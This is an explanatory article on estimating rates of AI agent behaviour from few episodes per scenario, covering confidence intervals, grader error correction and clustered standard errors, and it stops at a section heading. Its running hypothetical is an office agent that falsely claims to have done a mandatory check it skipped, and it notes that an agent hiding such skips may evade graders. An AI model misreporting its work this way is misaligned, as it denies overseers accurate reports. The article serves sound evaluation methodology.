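# Evaluating AI behaviour from a few episodes per scenario

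## What is being estimated when each scenario is run only a few times?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps. It reads instructions, calls tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and uses the results to choose its next step. Developers, government institutes and academic groups evaluate such agents. Some evaluations measure skill, such as how many software faults an agent can repair, and others measure conduct, such as how often an agent misreports its own work or gets around a restriction. Either way, the result is usually a percentage, often based on only one, three or five observations of each test situation. How far readers can rely on that percentage depends first on what it is a percentage of.

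### Episodes, scenarios and sources

An *episode* is one run of an AI system through a test situation, from first input to end. It is also called a run, rollout or trajectory. The test situation is a *scenario*, which evaluators can run repeatedly. In the documentation for Inspect, the open-source evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a scenario is a "sample" and each repetition is an "epoch", for instance in AISI's *Early Stopping*. This is awkward because in statistics a sample is the whole collection of observations.

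Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an office agent claims to have done a check that it skipped. She writes a template in which the agent must prepare a document, and company rules require a slow, tedious check before the document goes out. She makes several scenarios from the template, one each about an invoice, a payroll file and a customs form. The template is their *source*; in other evaluations the source may be a code repository or a simulated environment. She runs the agent through each scenario a few times, and a *grader* (a person, a program or another language model) decides whether the agent made the false claim in each episode.

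Actions are grouped within episodes, episodes within scenarios, and scenarios within sources, and the level at which one counts matters. An agent may take thirty actions in an episode, but the grader gives one verdict on the whole, so the episode is a single observation. Scenarios from one template also share wording and structure. According to *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a pipeline for auditing AI systems with generated conversations, this can make the results depend on one another, in which case the number of conversations overstates the independent information in them.

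A *rate* is the probability that an episode shows the behaviour in question, in one scenario or averaged over many. Evaluators can't observe a rate directly, so they estimate it from counts, such as a false claim in one of three episodes. The count also depends on the grader's rules. *ASSERT* notes that a finer rubric can lower the reported share of compliant conversations even when the system's behaviour hasn't changed.

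A *disposition* is a system's lasting pattern of behaviour, meaning how likely it is to act in a certain way in each kind of situation, including situations that no evaluator has tried. An agent that skips only the checks that take more than a minute has a different disposition from one that skips checks at random, though the two could skip checks at the same rate on a particular set of scenarios.

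### Why there are so few episodes

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe one run per task as standard practice in research papers, model releases and public leaderboards. To measure how much results vary from run to run, they ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, ten times with each of twelve combinations of model, settings and scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). The 60,000 episodes used 25.58 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and 1.88 million tool calls, or about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls per episode.

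Those episodes are short by the standards of 2026. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take a skilled person an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. In one test, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens. AISI's *Optimal stopping* observes that evaluation teams can afford fewer trials as each one becomes more expensive.

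Costs are easiest to see on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents on nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the median cost of one task ranged from $0.18 on a set of programming-contest problems to $3.26 on a fifty-task version of SWE-bench Verified, where the most expensive configuration cost $32 per task. Most HAL benchmarks have one trial per task, while Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of 89 command-line tasks, has five. HAL's 21,730 episodes cost about $40,000, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight repetitions would raise the total to roughly $320,000. The same article reports that a single attempt by OpenAI's o1 to replicate one machine-learning paper cost $400 in model fees, plus $66 for grading.

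Other benchmarks show a similar spread in cost. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. In *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents act on what other agents know, an episode cost between 0.2 and about 26 cents but took about 16 minutes on average. Each model tried each task three times.

Most evaluators do not say how uncertain their percentages are, though one would expect them to with so few observations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from 2018 to 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers all kinds of benchmarks, not only those for agents, and stops before the recent growth of agent testing. More recently, *How to Run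 Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that almost none of the tools for small-scale AI evaluation quantify uncertainty.

Published standards have begun to require more detailed reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, requires at least a confidence interval or standard error. Reports must also state the number of runs to receive full credit. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also directs evaluators to report uncertainty and possible sources of error.

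### Three targets

The evaluator of the office agent runs each of 20 scenarios three times. The grader, who in this invented case makes no mistakes, finds the false claim in 6 of the 60 episodes. This 10% rate could estimate three different things.

One possible target is the rate pᵢ in a single scenario i, for example the probability that the agent lies about the payroll check. Only three episodes give direct evidence about each pᵢ, so the observed share can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. This target is relevant when the scenario closely resembles something the agent will do at work, or when a single failure there would be serious.

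Another quantity she might be estimating is the average over the fixed set of 20 scenarios she tested, (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₀)/20. This is enough for a developer who runs the same 20 scenarios on every new version of the agent to see whether it has become worse.

The last is the average over the wider population that the 20 situations came from, which is all the jobs with a tedious mandatory check that she might have written up. Most readers of a safety evaluation have something like this in mind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls accuracy on the fixed set benchmark accuracy and accuracy over the wider population generalized accuracy. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, warns that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's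 questions without differing significantly over the population those questions came from.

The hard part is defining the population that the scenarios represent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explicitly assumes that evaluators draw their questions at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. But in the review by Bean and colleagues, only 7.0% of benchmarks relied solely on random sampling from a defined task space, while 12.3% relied solely on readily available data. People who test for misbehaviour often write scenarios precisely because they expect them to provoke it. Their population is then at best "situations of this provoking kind", and a 10% rate there is little evidence of the rate in ordinary work. Running more episodes does not solve this problem. As *ASSERT* explains, a kind of situation that the audit never generates cannot affect the audit's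 rate, and more conversations only make the estimate of the audit's own target more precise.

### Chance within scenarios, differences between them

An agent may behave differently when it is run through the same scenario twice. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three runs, which *SaaS-Bench* takes as a sign of a deterministic failure. Three runs are weak evidence for that, because a model that does well one time in five would still fail all three about half the time.

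*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a literature review, lists the sampling of the model's output, the hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure itself as sources of this randomness. Evaluators cannot remove it just by setting the temperature to 0, at which a model should in theory always produce the same output. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated their experiment at that setting, the best and worst of ten passes still differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in each of their twelve configurations, even though each score was an average over 500 tasks.

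Scenarios also differ from one another, since some checks are more tedious than others and some are easier to fake. Data from Bjarnason and colleagues show variation both between tasks and between attempts at the same task. For the coding agent DeepSWE-preview on one scaffold, they estimate that five attempts would all succeed on 15.5% of tasks and that at least one would succeed on 52.9%. Five attempts would therefore give mixed results on roughly 37% of tasks and would all fail on 47%.

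A short formula separates the two. Record an episode as 1 if the agent misbehaves and 0 if it does not, and let P be the average rate over the population. For one episode of one randomly chosen scenario,

P(1 − P) = variance of pᵢ between scenarios + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The left side is the total variance. On the right, the first term measures differences between scenarios and the second measures chance within them. Miller splits the variance of evaluation scores in general the same way. When P is 10%, the total is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If every scenario has a rate of exactly 10%, the first term is zero and all of the variance comes from chance. The second term is zero if one scenario in ten always produces the behaviour and the other nine never do, so differences between scenarios account for the full 0.09. Miller gives an intermediate case in which scenario averages are spread evenly from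 0 to 1, so differences contribute 1/12 and chance contributes 1/6. Statisticians call the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios the intraclass correlation.

An evaluation with one episode per scenario cannot distinguish the two extreme cases, because the total is the same in both. In either case, about a tenth of the results are ones and the rest are zeros. Telling the cases apart requires running each scenario more than once.

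The two kinds of variation also affect the three targets differently. For a single scenario, the estimate is uncertain only because of chance variation between runs. The same is true for the fixed set, since the test includes all 20 of its scenarios. For the wider population, the choice of those 20 scenarios adds uncertainty. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, separates the two kinds of variation when it ranks models against human scores. In that ranking, the limited set of questions contributed more uncertainty than the variation between runs.

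### What an interval claims

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, and the 95% describes the method that produced the range. If the evaluator repeated her whole evaluation a thousand times, about 950 of the resulting intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually contain it is the method's *coverage*. A method labelled 95% may have a coverage of only 80%, particularly with small samples, and a user who sees one interval can't tell. Arawjo therefore tests methods on simulations where the true values are known, and prefers those with coverage slightly above 95%. His software doesn't report statistics on fewer than 15 items, and by that standard the three episodes of one scenario are too few.

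A *credible interval* comes from Bayesian statistics. The analyst states how plausible each possible rate is before seeing the data, then updates this with the results. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the updated probability, so anyone who accepts the starting assumptions can say "there is a 95% probability that the rate lies in this range". Credible and confidence intervals typically agree on large data sets, as Arawjo's essay *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out, but with three episodes the starting assumptions can matter a good deal. The essay also warns that when AI companies publish error bars, the bars mostly span one standard error either side of the estimate, which gives them only about a 68% chance of containing the true value.

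Repeating the evaluation means running the same 20 scenarios again if the target is the fixed set, but writing 20 new ones each time if the target is the wider population. An interval can have good coverage for one target and bad coverage for the other. For example, NIST found that the simplest method, which treats each question's score as one observation, gives intervals that are valid for the wider population but needlessly wide for the fixed benchmark.

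### Sixty episodes, two patterns

The evaluator's 6 false claims can fall among her 20 scenarios in many ways. Here are two of them.

| | Scenarios with 0 of 3 | Scenarios with 1 of 3 | Scenarios with 3 of 3 | Misbehaving episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 14 | 6 | 0 | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Pattern B | 18 | 0 | 2 | 6 of 60 (10%) |

In pattern A, six scenarios show one false claim each. The agent may lie about a tenth of the time in every scenario and happen to have done so in these six, or it may be somewhat more likely to lie in these six than in the rest. With only three episodes per scenario, it is hard to tell which. In pattern B, the agent lied every time in two scenarios and never in the other 18, which is hard to explain with a uniform 10% rate. Something about those two scenarios seems to trigger the lying.

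Real evaluations show the same contrast. NIST compared two tasks from a reasoning benchmark, one with word problems about small tables and one on the validity of logical arguments. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on both. Results on the table problems were more consistent within each question and varied more between questions, which leans towards pattern B. Results on the logical arguments were less consistent within each question and varied less between questions.

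A report that gives only "10%" doesn't distinguish pattern A from pattern B. Yet a developer trying to fix the agent would know where to look only in pattern B. If the evaluator had happened to leave out the two bad scenarios in B, she would have reported 0 failures in 54 episodes, while leaving out any two scenarios in A would still have left some failures. Should both results carry the same margin of error? If she has money for 20 more episodes, should she run the old scenarios a fourth time or write new ones?

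## How uncertain is a rate computed from a few dozen episodes?

If the 60 episodes of the office agent were independent, patterns A and B would have the same margin of error, because only the total of 6 false claims in 60 would matter. Independence here means that every episode has the same probability P of a false claim, and that knowing one result does not help predict another. This would hold if the evaluator had drawn 60 scenarios at random and run each once. Running one scenario three times violates the assumption whenever the probability of a false claim differs between scenarios, and pattern B violates it badly. The calculations below still assume independence, to show how much uncertainty small numbers alone create.

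### The normal approximation

An episode recorded as 1 or 0 has variance P(1 − P), so the share of misbehaving episodes among n independent ones, written p̂, has variance P(1 − P)/n. According to the central limit theorem, the distribution of such a share approaches the bell-shaped normal distribution as n grows. A normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. The evaluator doesn't know P, so she puts p̂ in its place and gets

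p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 6 of 60, the square root (the standard error) is √(0.09/60) = 0.0387, and the interval runs from 2.4% to 17.6%.

Both approximations in this derivation are poor when few episodes contain misbehaviour. The normal curve is symmetric, but a count with a low expected value is skewed, since it cannot fall below zero but can easily be twice its expected value. Substituting p̂ for P causes more error. A sample that happens to contain few false claims gives both a low estimate and a small standard error, so the interval is too low and too narrow. If no episode contains misbehaviour, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. The interval also has no width when every episode does. For either of the two bad scenarios in pattern B, with 3 false claims in 3 episodes, it runs from 100% to 100%. The formula can also give impossible values, such as the negative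 lower limit that results from one, two or three false claims in 60 episodes.

These failures can be common. If the agent's true rate is 2%, sixty episodes will contain no false claims with probability 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. The interval is then the single point 0%, which misses the true rate. The interval labelled 95% therefore covers the true rate only about 70% of the time in this case.

### Three better intervals

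The *Wilson interval* keeps the normal curve but doesn't put p̂ in place of P. It contains every rate P for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard deviations, with the standard deviation computed from that same P. Squaring the condition |p̂ − P| ≤ z√(P(1 − P)/n), where z = 1.96, gives a quadratic equation in P. Its two solutions are the limits:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

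The centre of this interval is close to the rate after adding two misbehaving and two well-behaved episodes to the data. For 6 misbehaving episodes out of 60, the centre is 12.4% instead of the observed 10%, and the interval runs from 4.7% to 20.1%.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. Its lower limit is the rate at which 6 or more false claims in 60 would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which 6 or fewer would have that probability. The limits are quantiles of beta distributions, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. With x misbehaving episodes out of n, the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1) and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). For 6 of 60 this gives 3.8% to 20.5%. The method guarantees a coverage of at least 95% at every true rate, but its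 intervals are usually wider than they need to be.

The *Beta-posterior interval* is a credible interval. If its starting assumption, called the *prior*, is that all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible, the updated distribution after misbehaviour in x of n episodes is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). For 6 of 60, that is Beta(7, 55), and its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles give an interval of 4.7% to 20.2%.

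| Method | 6 of 60 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.4 to 17.6% | −20.0 to 86.7% | 100 to 100% |
| Wilson | 4.7 to 20.1% | 6.1 to 79.2% | 43.9 to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 3.8 to 20.5% | 0.8 to 90.6% | 29.2 to 100% |
| Beta posterior (uniform prior) | 4.7 to 20.2% | 6.8 to 80.6% | 39.8 to 99.4% |

For the whole evaluation, the three better methods nearly agree, and the normal interval is too low. It includes a true rate of 3%, for instance, even though an agent with that rate would make six or more false claims in 60 episodes less than 1% of the time. For a single scenario with one false claim in three episodes, every method gives an interval that covers almost the whole range of possible rates, so the evaluator has learned that the agent can lie about the payroll check but very little about how often it does.

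Suppose experience with similar agents leads the evaluator to start from a different prior, Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10% and puts most of its weight on low rates. One false claim in three then gives an interval of 2% to 38%, instead of 7% to 81%. With 6 of 60, the same change of prior moves the interval only slightly, to 4.2%–18.0%.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on simulated evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem). They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent observations) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 observations, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger in smaller samples,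 and only the Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size.

One can check the shortfall by hand for the smallest samples. If true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, three observations are equally likely to give 0, 1, 2 or 3 successes. The normal interval has zero width at 0 and 3 successes, so its coverage cannot exceed 50%. The same calculation for ten observations gives about 77%.

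The design favours the Beta-posterior interval because the simulated rates come from the uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees average coverage of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues reran the simulations with rates from other distributions, including one concentrated around 17%, and with fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The wrong prior mainly made the Beta-posterior intervals too wide, but this effect faded quickly as the data grew. The intervals' coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal interval. The researchers recommend either the Wilson or the Beta-posterior interval and consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious for ordinary use.

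Another simulation grouped the questions into clusters that differed in difficulty. In small samples, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached its stated coverage. The methods that assume independence did not, and neither did the normal interval with clustered standard errors, the usual correction when questions within a cluster resemble one another.

Arawjo ran a larger test for his software package, evalstats, with rates closer to those an evaluator of misbehaviour meets. Seven of his twelve simulated rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the normal approximation is weakest. He also tested the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the observed data and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. The coverage of nominal 95% intervals was as follows.

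| Observations | Normal | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

The bootstrap fails for the same reason as the normal interval. If the AI misbehaved in none of the observed episodes, no sample drawn from them can contain misbehaviour, so the interval again has zero width. Arawjo strongly advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 observations.

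Averages over many rates can hide bad cases, so Arawjo also reports coverage at the worst combination of rate and sample size, which was 16.6% for the normal interval, 90.8% for Wilson and 95.0% for Clopper-Pearson. The normal interval did better on small samples drawn from real benchmark results, which contain fewer extreme rates. Its coverage there was 84.9% at 15 observations and 94.9% at 100. Arawjo recommends Wilson for a single rate. Clopper-Pearson intervals were about 10% wider on average, which seems acceptable where someone will rely on the upper limit as a safety claim.

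### When the normal approximation is good enough

Miller defends the normal approximation by arguing that the central limit theorem applies to any evaluation with finite variance and a large number of questions. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary for such evaluations unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation is appropriate with thousands of examples. They disagree with him mostly about what counts as large, and they decline to name a threshold because it would depend too much on the case.

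Whether a sample is large enough for the normal interval depends roughly on the number of episodes with the rarer outcome, not the total number. If a coding agent solves 250 of 500 tasks, the normal and Wilson intervals are both 45.6% to 54.4%. If an agent misbehaves in 10 of 500 episodes, the normal interval is 0.8% to 3.2% and the Wilson interval is 1.1% to 3.6%. Miller's advice suits skill benchmarks, which often have middling scores and hundreds of questions. An evaluation of rare misbehaviour may have 500 episodes and still be too small for the normal interval. The Wilson interval is no harder to compute and agrees with the normal interval when the sample is large enough, so there is little reason not to use it every time.

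### When the grader makes mistakes

All these intervals take the grader's verdicts as correct. Suppose instead that the evaluator has a language model grade the episodes. Its *sensitivity* s is the share of misbehaving episodes that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* f is the share of well-behaved episodes that it flags wrongly. (Many papers use specificity, which is 1 − f.) If P is the true rate, the flagged rate F is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

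F = sP + f(1 − P).

Solving for P gives

P = (F − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction in this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, the correction assumes that the grader does better than guessing, so s must be greater than f. If s and f were equal, the grader would flag good and bad episodes at the same rate, and its flags would carry no information about P.

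If a grader flags 2% of episodes and has a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected rate of misbehaviour is (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 1.3%. In 10,000 episodes, the model would misbehave in about 127, and the grader would flag 101 of those. It would also flag 99 of the 9,873 well-behaved episodes, so nearly half of its 200 flags would be false alarms.

When a behaviour is rare, almost all episodes are well-behaved, so even a small false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. If the true rate were 0.1%, the same grader would catch 8 of the 10 misbehaving episodes in 10,000 and raise about 100 false alarms. The flagged rate would be 1.1%, about eleven times the true one. This grader's flagged rate levels off near 1% as the true rate approaches zero, so an evaluator who treats the two rates as equal could never see the agent improve beyond that. For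 common behaviours, misses outnumber false alarms and the flagged rate is too low. With this grader, the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 4.8%. If it flagged 6 of the office agent's 60 episodes, the corrected rate would be 11.4%.

Low sensitivity can matter even more. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines language-model grading of transaction agents in production, where the grader caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a grader missed four in five bad episodes and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be five times the flagged rate. The paper offers such multiples only as illustrations, because it measured sensitivity on failure patterns, not on single conversation turns. In the paper's main batch the grader flagged nothing, so the corrected rate is zero whether the sensitivity is 0.2 or 0.9. The paper concludes that a flagged rate of 0% cannot bound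 the true rate without independent human labels.

### Carrying the grader's uncertainty into the interval

If the evaluator knew s and f exactly, she could apply the correction to both ends of her interval. The Wilson limits for 6 flagged episodes out of 60, 4.7% and 20.1%, would become 4.6% and 24.2%. In practice she has to estimate s and f from a calibration set of episodes that people have also graded, and these estimates have margins of error too.

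Suppose the false-positive rate of 1% comes from one false alarm among 100 well-behaved episodes. Its Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. Even if the flagged rate of 2% were exact, the corrected rate, estimated at 1.3%, could then lie anywhere from zero to about 2.5%. (The formula gives a negative number when the false-positive rate exceeds the flagged rate, and this is treated as zero.)

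A standard approximation shows which source of uncertainty matters most. When the evaluation and the calibration set are independent, the variance of the corrected rate is about

[Var(F) + (1 − P)² Var(f) + P² Var(s)] / (s − f)².

When P is small, nearly all the variance of the false-positive rate carries over into the estimate, while the variance of the sensitivity is multiplied by P² and hardly matters. Suppose the calibration set contains the 100 well-behaved episodes above and 50 misbehaving ones, of which the grader caught 40. For the office agent, with 6 of 60 episodes flagged, about 93% of the estimate's variance comes from having only 60 episodes. For an evaluation with 5,000 episodes and 2% flagged, about 96% comes from the uncertain false-positive rate. In the second case, running more episodes would barely help, and the evaluator should instead have people check more well-behaved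 ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the calibration error and an adaptive way to allocate human labels to shorten the interval.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the correction becomes unstable when its divisor, s − f, is small. With a sensitivity of 30% and a false-positive rate of 20%, a change of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the corrected rate by ten percentage points.

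Simulation is an alternative to the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a comparison of human and AI reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs taken from different reviews as similar or dissimilar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then resampled its 82 papers 10,000 times, each time also drawing new values for the model's two error rates and applying the correction. It used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

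This procedure gives no uncertainty for an error rate if the calibration set happens to contain no errors of that kind. The study draws new values from binomial distributions with the observed rates, so an observed false-positive rate of zero would stay at zero in all 10,000 draws. Drawing from a Beta posterior avoids this. Arawjo suggests a similar remedy for graders that agree perfectly with the human labels, which is to add two invented items to the labelled set, one false alarm and one miss, and to disclose them. He also warns against skipping the correction because agreement is high. In his simulations, statistical tests that used a grader with a kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) could still find a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time.

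The grader's error rates measured on one system may also be wrong for another. Fiedler notes that reusing a calibration set across models assumes that the grader errs equally often on all of them. The study of reviewers relied on a similar assumption, since its calibration set contained no pairs of human reviews. This assumption is especially doubtful for misbehaviour, because an agent that hides a skipped check well will probably get past the grader more often than a clumsy one.

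*Prediction-powered inference*, the method in Arawjo's software, avoids it by having people grade a random subset of the episodes being evaluated. The estimate is the misbehaviour rate people find in that subset plus a correction. The correction is the grader's flagged rate on all episodes minus its flagged rate on the subset, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. If people find misbehaviour in 3% of the subset, and the grader flags 4% of the subset and 5% of all episodes, the estimate with a multiplier of 1 is 3% + (5% − 4%) = 4%. The software requires at least 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises 30 or more for each system. With only 60 episodes, it would be about as easy for people to grade all of them.

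## How much do repeated episodes add when they resemble one another?

The intervals above were calculated as if the office agent's 60 episodes were 60 separate pieces of evidence. In pattern B, two scenarios always produced the lie and the other 18 never did, so the first episode of each scenario was enough to predict the other two. The repeats added almost no information about how common such scenarios are. A repeat adds less the more closely episodes of the same scenario resemble one another.

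### From correlation to effective sample size

The intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios, is written ρ (the Greek letter rho):

ρ = variance of pᵢ between scenarios / P(1 − P).

ρ is also the correlation between two episodes of the same randomly chosen scenario. Given the scenario, the episodes are independent draws with the same rate pᵢ, so their covariance is the variance of pᵢ across scenarios. Dividing that by the variance of a single episode gives ρ. If ρ is 0, two episodes of one scenario are no more alike than episodes of different scenarios, and if it is 1, they always agree.

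Write σ² for P(1 − P), and suppose the evaluator runs k scenarios m times each, which makes n = km episodes. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all the pairs, with each pair counted twice. The m episodes of one scenario contribute m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so their sum has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The scenarios are independent of one another, so the sum over all k scenarios has k times this variance. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

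Var(p̂) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part before the bracket is the variance that n independent episodes would give. Survey statisticians, who met the same problem when they interviewed several people in each household or village, call the bracket the *design effect*. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent episodes that would give the same precision.

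| ρ | 20 scenarios, 3 episodes each | 20 scenarios, 10 episodes each | 20 scenarios, unlimited episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 200 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 50 | 105 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 54 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 36 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The last column follows from writing the variance as (σ²/k) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. Adding repeats shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/m term, so the effective sample size can never exceed k/ρ. When ρ is 0.5, an evaluator who adds repeats to go from 60 episodes to 200 gains the equivalent of about six independent episodes.

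### The two patterns again

An evaluator can estimate ρ by comparing two averages of squared differences. One measures how far the scenarios' observed shares p̂ᵢ lie from the overall share, and the other how much episodes vary within a scenario:

M_between = m × Σ(p̂ᵢ − p̂)² / (k − 1)

M_within = m × Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) / (k(m − 1))

ρ̂ = (M_between − M_within) / (M_between + (m − 1) × M_within).

In pattern B, every scenario gave the same result all three times, so M_within is zero and the estimate of ρ is 1. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, so the 60 episodes count as 20, and the evaluator has in effect seen 2 bad scenarios out of 20. The Clopper-Pearson interval widens from 3.8–20.5% for 6 of 60 to 1.2–31.7% for 2 of 20, and the Wilson interval widens from 4.7–20.1% to 2.8–30.1%.

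In pattern A, M_between is 0.074 and M_within is 0.100, which gives an estimate of −0.10. A variance between scenarios can't be negative, but the estimate can fall below zero when the results are spread more evenly than chance would usually produce. Pattern A is slightly too even in this way because no scenario produced two false claims. The usual practice is to treat a negative estimate as zero, so the 60 episodes count as about 60 and the earlier intervals don't change.

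Three episodes per scenario aren't enough to estimate ρ well. If the scenarios' rates followed a beta distribution with an average of 10% and a ρ of 0.2, about 28% of evaluations of this size would have no scenario with more than one false claim. But mistaking a ρ of 0.2 for zero makes little difference here. With a ρ of 0.2, the effective sample size would be 43, and the Wilson interval would run from 4.1% to 22.5%. The error grows with the number of repeats, because the design effect multiplies ρ by m − 1.

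The calculations above apply to the wider population of situations. For the average over the fixed set of 20 scenarios, the only source of error is chance within scenarios, so the variance of the estimate is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by n, which M_within/n estimates. This gives a standard error of 4.1 percentage points in pattern A and zero in pattern B. Zero understates the uncertainty, for the same reason that the normal interval shrank to nothing in the previous section. The 18 clean scenarios could each have a rate of 3% and still produce 54 clean episodes about one time in five. Even so, pattern B gives a more precise estimate than pattern A for the fixed set, although its estimate for the population is less precise.

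This matters to a developer who reruns the same 20 scenarios on each new version. In pattern A, if every scenario has a rate of 10%, an unchanged agent would make three or fewer false claims about 14% of the time, so a drop from six to three is weak evidence of improvement. In pattern B, the same drop would probably mean that one of the two bad scenarios had stopped triggering false claims.

### Clustered standard errors

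Miller gives a formula that skips the estimate of ρ and works directly from the scores. It also allows groups of different sizes. Let s be the score of an episode or question, s̄ the overall average and SE the ordinary standard error. Then

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different episodes i and j in the same group, each counted in both orders. If episodes in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

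A quicker way to calculate the clustered standard error by hand is to add up the deviations from the average within each group, square each group's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n. In pattern B, each clean scenario has a total of 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 and each bad one has 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The squares add up to 16.2, so the clustered standard error is (√16.2)/60, or 6.7 percentage points, compared with a naive standard error of 3.9. In pattern A, the clustered standard error is 3.4 percentage points.

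Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three question-answering tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each text passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics questions in several languages.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Naive standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
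| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

The design effect is the square of the ratio, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 about as much as 710. RACE-H's effective size fell much less, to about 2,900. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow.

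The same reasoning applies to repeated answers to one question. Miller warns against pooling them and computing a standard error as though each were a new draw. He instead averages the answers to each question, then computes the standard error across those averages. For pattern B this gives a standard error of 6.9 points, which differs from 6.7 only because the calculation divides by 19 instead of 20.

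A clustered standard error corrects the width of a normal interval, but the interval is still symmetric and can extend below zero. In pattern B, 10% ± 1.96 × 6.7 percentage points runs from −3% to 23%. An evaluator can avoid the impossible lower limit by converting the standard error to an effective sample size, p̂(1 − p̂)/SE² = 0.09/0.0045 = 20, and using that in the Wilson formula. This adjustment matters most in small evaluations, where Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors alone did not restore coverage.

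### When there are only a few sources

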